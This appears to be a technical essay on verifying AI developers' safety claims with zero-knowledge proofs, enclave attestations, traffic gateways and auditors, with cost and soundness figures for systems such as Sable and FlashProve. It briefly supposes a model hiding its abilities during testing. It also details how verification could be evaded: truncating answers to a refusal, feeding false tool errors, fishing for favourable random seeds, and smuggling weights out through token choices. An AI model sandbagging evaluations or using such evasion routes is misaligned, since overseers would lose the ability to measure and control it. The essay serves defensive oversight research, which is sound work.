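The sumcheck method extends this idea to data the verifier can't see. Each round uses a random number that the prover couldn't foresee to turn a claim about a large sum into a claim about a sum half the size, until a single value is left to check against the commitments. With $n$ rounds, each involving a polynomial of degree at most $d$, and random numbers drawn from a set of size $|F|$, a false claim survives with probability at most $nd/|F|$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system built on sumcheck that draws its random numbers from a set of about $2^{124}$ elements. With 30 rounds of degree 3, the bound would be about $4 \times 10^{-36}$.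 Other parts of the system are weaker, and Solberg puts the error of the whole proof at about $2^{-103}$, which is still negligible.

The equations use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. If it wrapped around at 101, 103 and 2 would count as equal, and a cheating developer could replace one with the other. Solberg therefore limits the quantities in each equation so that none can wrap around.

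The statement also has to cover how the model picks its words and where it stops. In Sable, the verifier supplies a random number that helps determine the sampling seed, so the developer can't simply choose a seed that produces a harmless answer. The proof also shows that the model ended its answer where the text ends. A developer who kept only an opening refusal and cut off the dangerous instructions after it would fail the check. According to Solberg, FlashProve, the 400-billion-parameter prototype, would accept the shortened text as a valid reply.

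Sable's verifier also needs the full input, including any system prompt, and must get the commitment from a source other than the server under test. A filter that blocks answers after the model has written them would need separate evidence.

### From single answers to the 2%

Once the developer has a proof for each of the 500 answers, it has to decide how much to publish. South and colleagues describe three options.

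The simplest option is to publish all the proofs and answers as a bundle, which took up less than 100 megabytes for a test on recognising handwritten digits. The researchers consider the risk of someone copying the model by training on its answers to be lower when the answers come only from a benchmark. A hazard test poses a worse problem because the bundle would also publish the ten dangerous answers.

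The developer can also combine the individual proofs into a single proof that they are all valid. This takes more computation and still exposes the answers. South and colleagues see a use for it on blockchains but little reason to use it for publishing a test score.

The third option is a circuit, meaning a fixed set of equations, that takes the answers as hidden inputs and reveals only the score. For the running case, the developer would prove that there are weights $W$ and answers $y_1$ to $y_{500}$ such that

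$$H(W) = h, \qquad y_i = f(x_i, W), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{500} J(x_i, y_i) = 10$$

where $h$ is the published hash. A copier then learns the rate and whatever the prompts and the circuit reveal, but can't train on the answers. The developer has to build a new circuit for each kind of test, and someone has to inspect its scoring code.

Hiding the answers also hides the judge's mistakes. Readers could find these mistakes in a bundle that includes the answers, but a score-only proof would show only that the developer computed the total correctly from the judge's marks, even if those marks were wrong. A sensible compromise would be to publish only the score but let an auditor read the answers in confidence.

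The judge $J$ also adds computation to the proof. For a multiple-choice test, $J$ is a single comparison. If $J$ is a language model, the developer has to prove a second model run for every answer, or one extra run per judge if there is a panel. With a bundle, a verifier could run an open-weight judge directly on the published answers, so the developer wouldn't have to prove those extra runs.

South and colleagues tested their method on small models, including a language model that needed a proof for every token. They note that the developer can produce these proofs in parallel after the model has written its text. This lets a company answer customers immediately and prove the answers later, or only when someone challenges one.

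An auditor could also use random challenges to tie the 2% figure to the model in use without receiving the weights. With replay, 59 random checks would probably catch a 5% substitution. The same number would work here under the same conditions, because the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer that another model wrote.

### What the proofs cost

The 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* cited it as evidence that zero-knowledge checks were thousands of times slower than ordinary model runs and infeasible for large models. The two systems from November 2026 are less than 100 times slower than ordinary runs.

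Sable can prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds using one GPU. Solberg estimates that this costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but it still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text.

A test with 1,000 requests of this length would cost about $64 and take 92,500 seconds, or about 26 GPU-hours. Sable can also prove four requests together in 253 seconds, reducing the total to about 18 GPU-hours and $44. The verifier then has to see all four prompts and answers, which is acceptable for an auditor but not for customers who don't know one another. Adding a judge model of similar size that reads texts of similar length would roughly double the cost. Most hazard prompts and answers are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the cost would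 probably be lower. Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse such a proof for a model of this size.

The 59 random challenges would cost less than $4 at the same rate.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside cryptographers developed FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on a 4-bit-weight version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 17 billion of 400 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover loads the weights in pieces, so it needs only one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.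 The enclave test of Gemini, by contrast, needed the whole model to fit on its GPU.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 32 billion parameters, all used for each token | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used for each token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second at 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens per second |
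| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | 21 seconds on one thread |
| What it covers | Every token, random sampling and the stopping point | One token by default, or every token under a looser rule |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could generate proofs for all 12,000 private AILuminate prompts in one language in about 31 hours, even if each prompt and its answer totaled 1,024 tokens. Preparing the weights takes about 39 minutes and would only need to be done once for the whole test.

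FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second counts the text the model reads as well as the text it generates. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that in the main benchmark the researchers checked one generated token per request, the model's most likely next token. A developer who used only this default would need a separate proof for every token of an answer. The researchers also tried the looser rule that covers a whole reply and found no measurable difference in speed.

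Help Net Security reports that FlashProve has an overhead of about 72 times across the runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with prompt processing in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Solberg compares Sable with his own program, so the two overheads don't show which system is more efficient. On Solberg's analysis, FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per active parameter and token when Sable proves a model that uses all its parameters, but FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster when Sable proves a mixture of experts.

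Progress on mixtures of experts has been especially fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds at full load. If the hardware was comparable, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

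Other groups are working on the same problem. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving a language model's run from end to end. *NanoZK* proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with commitments. Its proofs total about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, so they would be much easier to attach to an answer than Sable's. But a model like Qwen2.5-32B is much larger, with 64 layers.

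### Why long agent tests remain out of reach

Dangerous-capability tests often let a model work for hours with tools, and it may read and write far more than Sable's 16,384 tokens. Proving time rises faster than the length of the text because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, compared with 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each, the same total.

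If part of the proving time grows in proportion to the text's length and the rest grows with the square of the length, the two timings imply that the first part takes about 205 seconds for the longer text and the second about 193. A million-token text is 61 times as long, so the first part would take 61 times as long and the second 61² times as long, for a total of about 8.5 days on one GPU. At Sable's prices the proof would cost about $500, so 100 such runs would cost $50,000.

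A large developer could afford that, but the GPU would run out of memory first, because the 16,384-token proof already used 72 of its 96 gibibytes. Leading models are also likely to need more computation per token. Nobody has yet shown a proof of this kind for a long agent run.

Even a longer proof couldn't fully verify an agent's results, because they also depend on the world outside the model. Suppose a model tries to break into a computer on a simulated network. A proof can show that the model chose a certain command after receiving the message "access denied", but not that the computer actually sent that message. A developer could make the model seem less capable by feeding it false error messages, and every proof about the model would still be valid. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) explicitly states that his system doesn't verify whether outside tools' outputs are true.

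Scoring can also require outside resources. South and colleagues mention HumanEval, a programming test that marks an answer by running the code the model wrote. To prove the score, the developer would also have to express the execution of that code as equations. For a test on a simulated network, the developer would have to do this for every computer on the network.

Signatures can supply some of the missing evidence. An independent operator of the network could sign each message it sends, and the proof could include a check of the signatures. Human judges could also sign their marks. The proof would then show that the developer had used genuine messages and added up genuine marks, but the public would have to trust the operator and the judges. If an enclave ran the network instead, the public would have to trust the hardware again. For long agent tests, a combination of these methods is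 probably more realistic than a single proof of everything.

### How proofs can leak the weights

Not every cryptographic proof is zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs give the verifier some of the encoded weights, and someone could collect enough of them over time to reconstruct the model.

Sable's encoding spreads the weights over a longer list of numbers. Suppose a model has only two weights, 7 and 3. The developer treats them as the line $7 + 3x$ and commits to its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. To show that it has encoded and used the weights correctly, the developer reveals the values at a few random points. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore both weights.

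Sable does the same with columns of up to $2^{23}$ weights, or about 8.4 million. It encodes such a column as $2^{24}$ numbers, and any half of them are enough to recover it. The numbers come in groups of four, so there are $2^{22}$ groups, and each proof opens 153 of them at random. After $T$ proofs, the expected share of groups that a copier has seen is

$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

The copier needs half, which gives

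$$T = \frac{2^{22}\ln 2}{153} \approx 19{,}000$$

The same 19,000 proofs open all the columns at once, so they reveal all the weights. At 6.4 cents each, producing them would cost the developer about $1,200.

An ordinary test could come close to this limit. If a developer published one proof for each of AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts in one language, readers would have about 35% of the groups. Proofs for a second language would take them past half, and they could then work out the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for open-weight models, where a customer without a GPU can use it to check that a hosting company is running the right model. Solberg plans to add a zero-knowledge layer for models whose weights are secret.

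FlashProve hides the weights by adding randomness. In the two-number example, the developer could keep 7 as the weight and replace 3 with a random number. A single value of the line would then reveal nothing about the weight, because any weight would fit that value with a suitable slope, but two values would still reveal it. This kind of hiding works only up to a fixed number of openings, which the developer must not exceed.

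According to Solberg, the limit for FlashProve is 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. One GPU would take nearly five years to reach it, but 1,000 GPUs producing proofs would take less than two days. The developer can then repeat the 39-minute preparation. The new commitment would presumably look different even if the weights were the same, because it contains new random numbers. For the 2% to apply to the new commitment, the developer would also have to prove that both commitments hide the same weights.

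A proof that hides the weights can still expose some of the training recipe. FlashProve's proofs reveal the model's architecture, so a rival could learn how many layers and experts a secret model has. South and colleagues' system also reveals the general type of model. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, and that the prototype doesn't protect against this. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule.

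Software bugs are another risk. A faulty verifier might accept a false score, and a faulty prover might reveal secret weights, so the developer has its own reason to have the prover checked. The FlashProve team wrote a machine-checked proof of its protocol in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, and its fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the prover hasn't been formally checked, and that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code match exactly.

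### When a proof fails to appear

A rival can also learn something when a developer fails to produce a proof. Many systems prove the output of an integer version of a model, while the developer serves a version that uses ordinary decimal arithmetic. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can make the two versions produce different tokens, and the developer then can't prove the answer it sent. Each failure therefore suggests that the secret model gave two tokens nearly equal probabilities.

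Song argues that any rate of such failures above zero eventually lets an observer tell two possible models apart. Suppose a rival suspects that a secret model is a copy of a public one. Suppose also that the public model would cause failures on 1% of a chosen set of prompts, and any other likely candidate would cause none. If the suspicion is right, 300 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. A system can therefore leak information even if every proof it produces is perfectly zero-knowledge, although identifying a model this way is far from recovering its weights, and Song's paper is a single-author preprint.

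Sable has a narrower version of the problem, because its calculation is undefined if certain numbers get too large. Solberg tested about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 long sequences designed to cause failures, and found none. Someone who knew the weights might still find an input that causes one.

Missing proofs can also distort a score. If a developer proves 495 of 500 answers and says the proofs for the other five failed for technical reasons, those five answers could all be dangerous. If ten of the 495 proven answers are dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 15 out of 500, or 3%. The safest rule is to count every missing proof as a dangerous answer.

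A developer might also refuse to answer until the verifier sends a new random number that gives a better result. If a prompt draws a dangerous answer 30% of the time, one extra attempt reduces the developer's chance of having to report a dangerous answer to 9%. The verifier should therefore send each random number only once and count refusals.

### The integer stand-in

Sable proves answers from an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't always behave like the original. Given the same preceding text from Wikipedia, the two chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. If the differences were spread at random, the two models would write the same 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. That estimate is rough because the differences are probably concentrated where the original gives its top candidates nearly equal probability.

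FlashProve has the same problem. Its integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies written with ordinary arithmetic matched the integer model's top choices at every position. Even an honest company that served the ordinary model could therefore almost never give an exact proof of a full reply.

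A model's wording can change without its answers getting worse. Sable's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for a common 8-bit version. But for two models from the newer Qwen3 family, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Solberg traced most of one model's arithmetic loss to a change in its answer style.

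A change of style could turn a borderline refusal into a partial answer, or the reverse, which could matter in a hazard test because a judge marks the text it reads. Neither Solberg's results nor the published accounts of FlashProve compare dangerous-answer rates. A proof that the integer model gives dangerous answers to 2% of prompts therefore doesn't establish the rate for the model customers use.

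The most reliable solution is to serve the integer model itself. Solberg built a program that does this and produces exactly the answers that Sable proves. With one user at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than the 8-bit version's 25.3. With 32 users, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process prompts. The extra computation is modest compared with that of the proof, but the developer's customers would also have to accept a slightly less accurate model. Greater precision would recover about a third of the lost accuracy and, by Solberg's estimate, add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

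Otherwise, the developer can run the hazard test on both versions and publish both rates. It can prove only the integer model's rate, so an auditor would have to check the other rate another way, such as replay with the weights. A small difference between the rates on 500 prompts would be reassuring for that test, but it would be little evidence of how the two versions compare on prompts designed to exploit their differences.

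### Proving only a sample of the work

A developer could reduce the work of proving a score by proving only part of each model run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) proposes replacing full proofs with sampling because full proofs take the prover so much work. Song's FlashProve-Next also uses sampling, which lets it avoid the stand-in. The company runs its ordinary model and commits to a record of the calculation. It then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the record are correct within normal rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

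The chance of catching a cheater follows the same formula as for random checks of whole answers. When half the work is wrong, checking 20 random blocks leaves a cheater about one chance in a million of going undetected. But a proof that anyone can check later has no verifier present to choose the blocks, so the developer chooses them by hashing its own record. A dishonest developer could keep changing a random number in the record until the hash selected only good blocks.

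Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants the chance of any success to be at most $2^{-40}$. Each attempt can therefore have at most a $2^{-104}$ chance of success, which takes about 105 blocks. The system checks three groups, so the total is 315. Detecting errors in 10% of the work takes 2,073 samples, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. If a trusted outside source supplies the random numbers, a less demanding setting needs only 153 samples.

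Checking a secret model still takes a lot of compute, even with sampling. With the 153-sample setting, FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a run of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song also demonstrated checks on a model with 30 billion parameters, but its weights were public. He has not yet finished proving that his faster design is zero-knowledge.

The default settings are also too loose for a hazard score. A provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which usually affects nearly all of the work. A developer could make a dangerous answer look safe with far fewer changes. If it replaced the first few words with "I can't help with that," the real model would probably continue the refusal. Those six or seven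 tokens would be about 3% of a 200-token answer, far below the limit.

A developer could use full proofs for the official test, where every token can affect the score, and sampled proofs, which need less computation, for everyday answers, where the main worry is that the developer has swapped in a different model. Both kinds of proof would have to refer to the same version of the model. If the full proofs covered an integer version and the sampled proofs covered one that uses ordinary arithmetic, the 2% result would still come from a different version than the one people use.

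## Proving claims about training and data

Some safety claims are about how a developer produced a model's weights. A developer might claim that it trained the model with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations, removed documents about making pathogens from the training data, or followed a stated procedure. A proof that the committed weights gave dangerous answers to 2% of hazard prompts doesn't show whether such claims are true.

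Claims about training and data need evidence from the training itself. Testing the finished model can't settle them, because different training histories can produce models that behave alike. If a model answers questions about pathogens badly, its training data may have contained nothing about them, or the developer may have trained it on that material and then trained it to answer badly. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may perform like a model that took far more compute to train. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, also call statistical tests unreliable for auditing, both those for whether a model was trained on a particular document and those for what mix of data its developer used.

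### A replay scheme that failed

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records the data used between them. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. Ordinary GPU training gives slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to accept a near match.

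The scheme relied on the idea that forging a consistent record would take at least as much work as training the model. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* cites two later papers that broke it. The first, from 2022, showed that a forger could use the method for making adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model) to create data that seemed to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. The second, from 2023, called the scheme even more broken than people thought. Duddu and colleagues conclude that a developer can easily evade it.

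Proof of learning had an argument that forgery should be hard, but no proof of soundness like that of a zero-knowledge system. A regulator that adopted it in 2021 would have been relying on a broken check a year later. Some of the newer designs below are less developed than proof of learning was, since nobody has yet built or tried to break them.

### Signed property cards

Developers often describe a model's data, training and test results in a model card, and readers have to trust what they write. Duddu and colleagues built Laminator to make the entries checkable. It runs each stage of a model's life in an enclave, which signs hashes of what went in and what came out. For a developer who wants to link a data filter to the 2% figure, there would be four stages:

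1. A dataset enclave reads the training data $D$, counts the documents that match a hazard filter, and signs the count together with $H(D)$.
2. A training enclave reads the data, the architecture $A$ and the training settings $T$, such as the learning rate. It trains the model and signs $H(D)$, $H(A)$, $H(T)$ and the hash of the resulting weights, $H(W)$.
3. A test enclave runs the hazard prompts and signs the 2% together with $H(W)$ and the hash of the test.
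4. An answering enclave signs $H(W)$ together with the hash of each question and answer it handles.

A verifier joins the cards by matching their hashes. $H(D)$ ties the filter to the training run, and $H(W)$ ties the run to the score and to the answers. If the developer trained the model further on hazardous documents, the weights would have a new hash, and no card would show where the new weights came from. Duddu and colleagues' dataset cards gave the mix of sexes and races in the data, but they say the method works for any property that someone can write as a Python program, so it would also work for a filter.

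In Laminator, measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. This excludes the overhead of running inside an enclave, which was high because Laminator had no GPU. A text classifier with 2 million parameters took about 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews, and the largest model had only 14.7 million parameters.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so the training program fetches documents from disk in random order. If the enclave hashed the whole file first, the machine's owner could swap a document afterwards. PAL\*M instead hashes each document as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A toy version would add them up, so three documents with the hashes 17, 5 and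 40 would give 62 in any order.

Asokan reports that this added 5.66% to training time in tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Checking a property of the dataset took about 68% longer with the attestation, but the developer only has to do this once per dataset.

Developers also clean, split and encode text before training, so the data checked by a filter and the data used for training have different hashes. PAL\*M provides a signed card for this conversion. Without that card, a dishonest developer could add documents after filtering without invalidating any of the other cards.

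These cards have the same weaknesses as enclaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, so a developer that extracted a signing key from its own server, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could sign a card for training that never happened. A genuine card also shows only that a program ran, so if the filter program has a bug, the enclave will sign the wrong count.

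### Proving the training steps

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these hardware risks, but proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that it produced a given answer. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors, and an update, which changes the weights. The developer has to prove all three for every step and show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

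*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the proving times of earlier systems. Garg and colleagues gave the first practical protocols in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The proof took 600 seconds for a model with about 1,000 parameters. Kaizen, in 2024, could prove the training of a neural network that recognises images. For a network with 10.1 million parameters, proving each training step took 882 seconds, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days to prove.

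Fine-tuning is easier to prove, because the developer can freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of this training takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take 69 hours to prove on one GPU. That is practical for a short round of safety training, but not for a model's entire training.

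A proof of fine-tuning can also enforce rules about data. With the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer can't produce a valid proof after using a disallowed document, exceeding a quota, skipping an update or changing a setting. Outsiders see hashes of the starting and final weights, a commitment to the data, the budgets, and whether the run met the policy, but they don't see the documents.

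Proofs of training usually don't keep the training procedure secret. Balan and colleagues point out that the public proof or the checking program encodes the procedure, which is often a trade secret. A developer that uses such a proof therefore also reveals its procedure to rivals.

### Proving the outcome instead

zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, lets a developer prove the result of running a finished model once over a text. They call this a proof of training, though it doesn't prove any training step. The auditor first chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values, and the developer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the text only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to it. In the benchmarks, the text was 512 tokens long.

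The standard measure is the loss, which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer that claims to have trained its model this way could support the claim by proving a similar drop.

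An auditor could also test whether hazardous data was left out of training by choosing papers about pathogens and checking that the model's loss on them is high. This would be weak evidence, because training on ordinary biology papers may also lower that loss, and a developer could probably raise it with a little further training that leaves most of the knowledge in place.

Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. These times are sums of timings for separate operations on synthetic numbers, and some of the timings are interpolated, so they don't show how long a complete proof of a real model would take. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour more for the largest model, but the developer has to do it only once.

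The proof takes no more computation for a longer training run because it doesn't cover the backward passes, the updates, the training data or the compute used. If a developer used ten times the compute it had promised, the proof would still be valid. Like the proofs of scores, it applies to an integer copy of the model. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origins.

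### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026 Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their target is an extra 2% to 10%, which they hope to reach by proving only random samples of the work:

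1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the training specification, the data, the starting weights and any limits it promises to keep.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash selected intermediate numbers, and the developer publishes the codes.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of its numbers at random. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that those numbers follow from the specification.

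The repeated step has to match the original bit for bit. This requires slower software, which accounts for most of the overhead. The developer also has to store a lot of data. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

To enforce a compute limit, each proof carries a running total:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

where $f_t$ is the number of operations in step $t$. If each step takes $10^{20}$ operations and the limit is $10^{25}$, the developer can prove 100,000 steps and no more. The total covers only the declared run, though. It leaves out training on another cluster and the compute that went into a larger model whose answers became training data.

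Sampling catches large deviations much better than small ones. With 4,605 random entries from a table of numbers, the auditor would almost certainly notice if 1% of them were wrong, but would miss an error in 0.01% of them about 63% of the time. Sampling whole training steps has the same limitation. If a developer uses hazardous documents in 100 of a million steps and the auditor checks 1,000 steps at random, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing all 100. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking compute limits than to checking that certain documents were absent, because a developer needs many extra steps to exceed a compute limit by much.

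Checking more steps would soon require a lot of computing time. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving one whole training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, so 1,000 steps would take about 300 days. They expect auditors to check small parts of most steps, and they estimate that verification would cost in total a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

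Little of this exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%. By comparison, Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its 405-billion-parameter model. The proof system is still a plan, with 13 open problems and an estimated 36 months until a proof of concept. The riskiest problem is proving a backward pass in the arithmetic that GPUs use, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million parameters. If this turns out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol. The plan also leaves out mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning (training by reward), both increasingly important for leading models. It is a serious research programme, but the word "possible" in its title is premature.

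### Sampling a cluster's traffic

A developer that has agreed to a limit on training could keep to it in the declared run and secretly train another model on the same machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre, so that the developer can't easily get the results of secret training out.

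All the cables to the outside world would run through a gateway. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each packet where someone could hide a message, even out the packet timing, hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter on the cable to the verifier would let the developer confirm that nothing but hashes was sent. The developer would store the contents. Later the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the developer would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would compare it with the declared work, for example by replaying a customer's prompt through the declared model. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

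The gateway would monitor prompts and answers but not training, because the traffic between GPUs stays inside the building. A developer could also smuggle out a secret model by hiding it in the answers. Replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in the choice of each token. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and the developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the room for hidden data.

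Like the proposal for training proofs, the gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues have run a small software simulation and think a few engineers could build a demonstration device within months. The scheme would also need guards and inspections to ensure the developer had no other way to get data out, such as a hidden radio.

### What a clean filter result leaves open

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 contain useful information about making pathogens, and its filter recognises 99% of those. The developer removes those 99,000 and trains on the rest. A proof that no document in the training set matched the filter would be correct, but the set would still contain 1,000 hazardous documents. A developer with a narrower filter could publish the same proof while leaving in many more. The verifier therefore has to examine the filter, including how many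 known hazardous documents it misses.

Proofs based on samples are weaker still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would run a public classifier on randomly chosen documents from the committed dataset. If none of 3,000 documents matched, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the dataset would match. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, that could still mean almost 10 million matches. Because the classifier is public, a dishonest developer could also reword documents until they passed.

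Even a perfect filter wouldn't show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. The model might work out a dangerous method from ordinary textbooks, learn it in a later round of training or look it up with a search tool. To support a claim about the model's knowledge, the developer needs to test its dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. A low score might mean that the model was hiding its abilities, but proof that it wasn't trained on the most relevant documents would make this less likely.

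### What the evidence reveals about the recipe

| Evidence | What it establishes about training | What a rival learns about the recipe | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed property cards | Which data and settings produced the weights | The published property, and any settings it can guess | Working prototypes |
| Proofs of training steps | That each proven step followed the procedure | Usually the procedure itself | Small models and fine-tuning |
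| Proof of the finished model's loss | Nothing about the steps | The architecture | Operations timed separately |
| Sampled proofs of pre-training | That the sampled work matches the specification | The number of layers, the rough scale and the compute used | Design, with some parts measured |
| Traffic records | That the sampled traffic matches the declared work | Little, apart from how busy the cluster is | Design |

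The hashes on the property cards can reveal training details to rivals. Nobody can guess a whole dataset, but a file of training settings may contain only a few numbers, each with few plausible values. A rival could guess these settings and check them against the hash, unless the developer adds a random number to the file before hashing it. If two models' cards show the same dataset hash, a rival also learns that the developer used the same data for both.

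The running total in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design is public, so a rival could see how much compute the developer had used at each proven step. This reveals more than is needed to check a legal compute limit. In principle, the developer could keep the total hidden and prove only that it was below $10^{25}$.

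## Human auditors and the law on disclosure

Most methods for proving claims about training are still at the design stage, so outsiders who want to check a company's records usually depend on auditors the company lets in. The auditors read the confidential material and publish their conclusions, and the public has to trust them instead of a chipmaker or a mathematical proof. But auditors can judge things that no proof system can express, such as whether a company's argument that its model is safe makes sense.

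The developer and the auditor first agree on what the auditor may see, how it must protect the material and what it may publish. The auditor then works under a confidentiality agreement, often in the developer's offices or on its computers. Before publication, the developer reads the draft to correct errors and ask for redactions. The auditor publishes a public version, and the full version may go to the company's board or a regulator. For the 2% figure, an auditor could read all 500 answers, check whether any prompts were dropped, regrade a sample and publish one sentence confirming the rate. Someone trying to copy the model would learn hardly anything from that sentence beyond the figure.

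An auditor that needs the developer's money or goodwill has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Redactions can remove the evidence a reader needs. Auditors can't forget a training recipe once they have seen it, which is a problem because the same few organisations work for competing developers. For example, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using a "clean team", as companies do in mergers, to read the secrets and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. A developer can also divide the material among several auditors.

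### Four levels of assurance

A statement that "independent experts reviewed the model" could mean that they sent it prompts for three weeks or spent three years reading internal messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor might tell the public | What could still be wrong |
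|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | A three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
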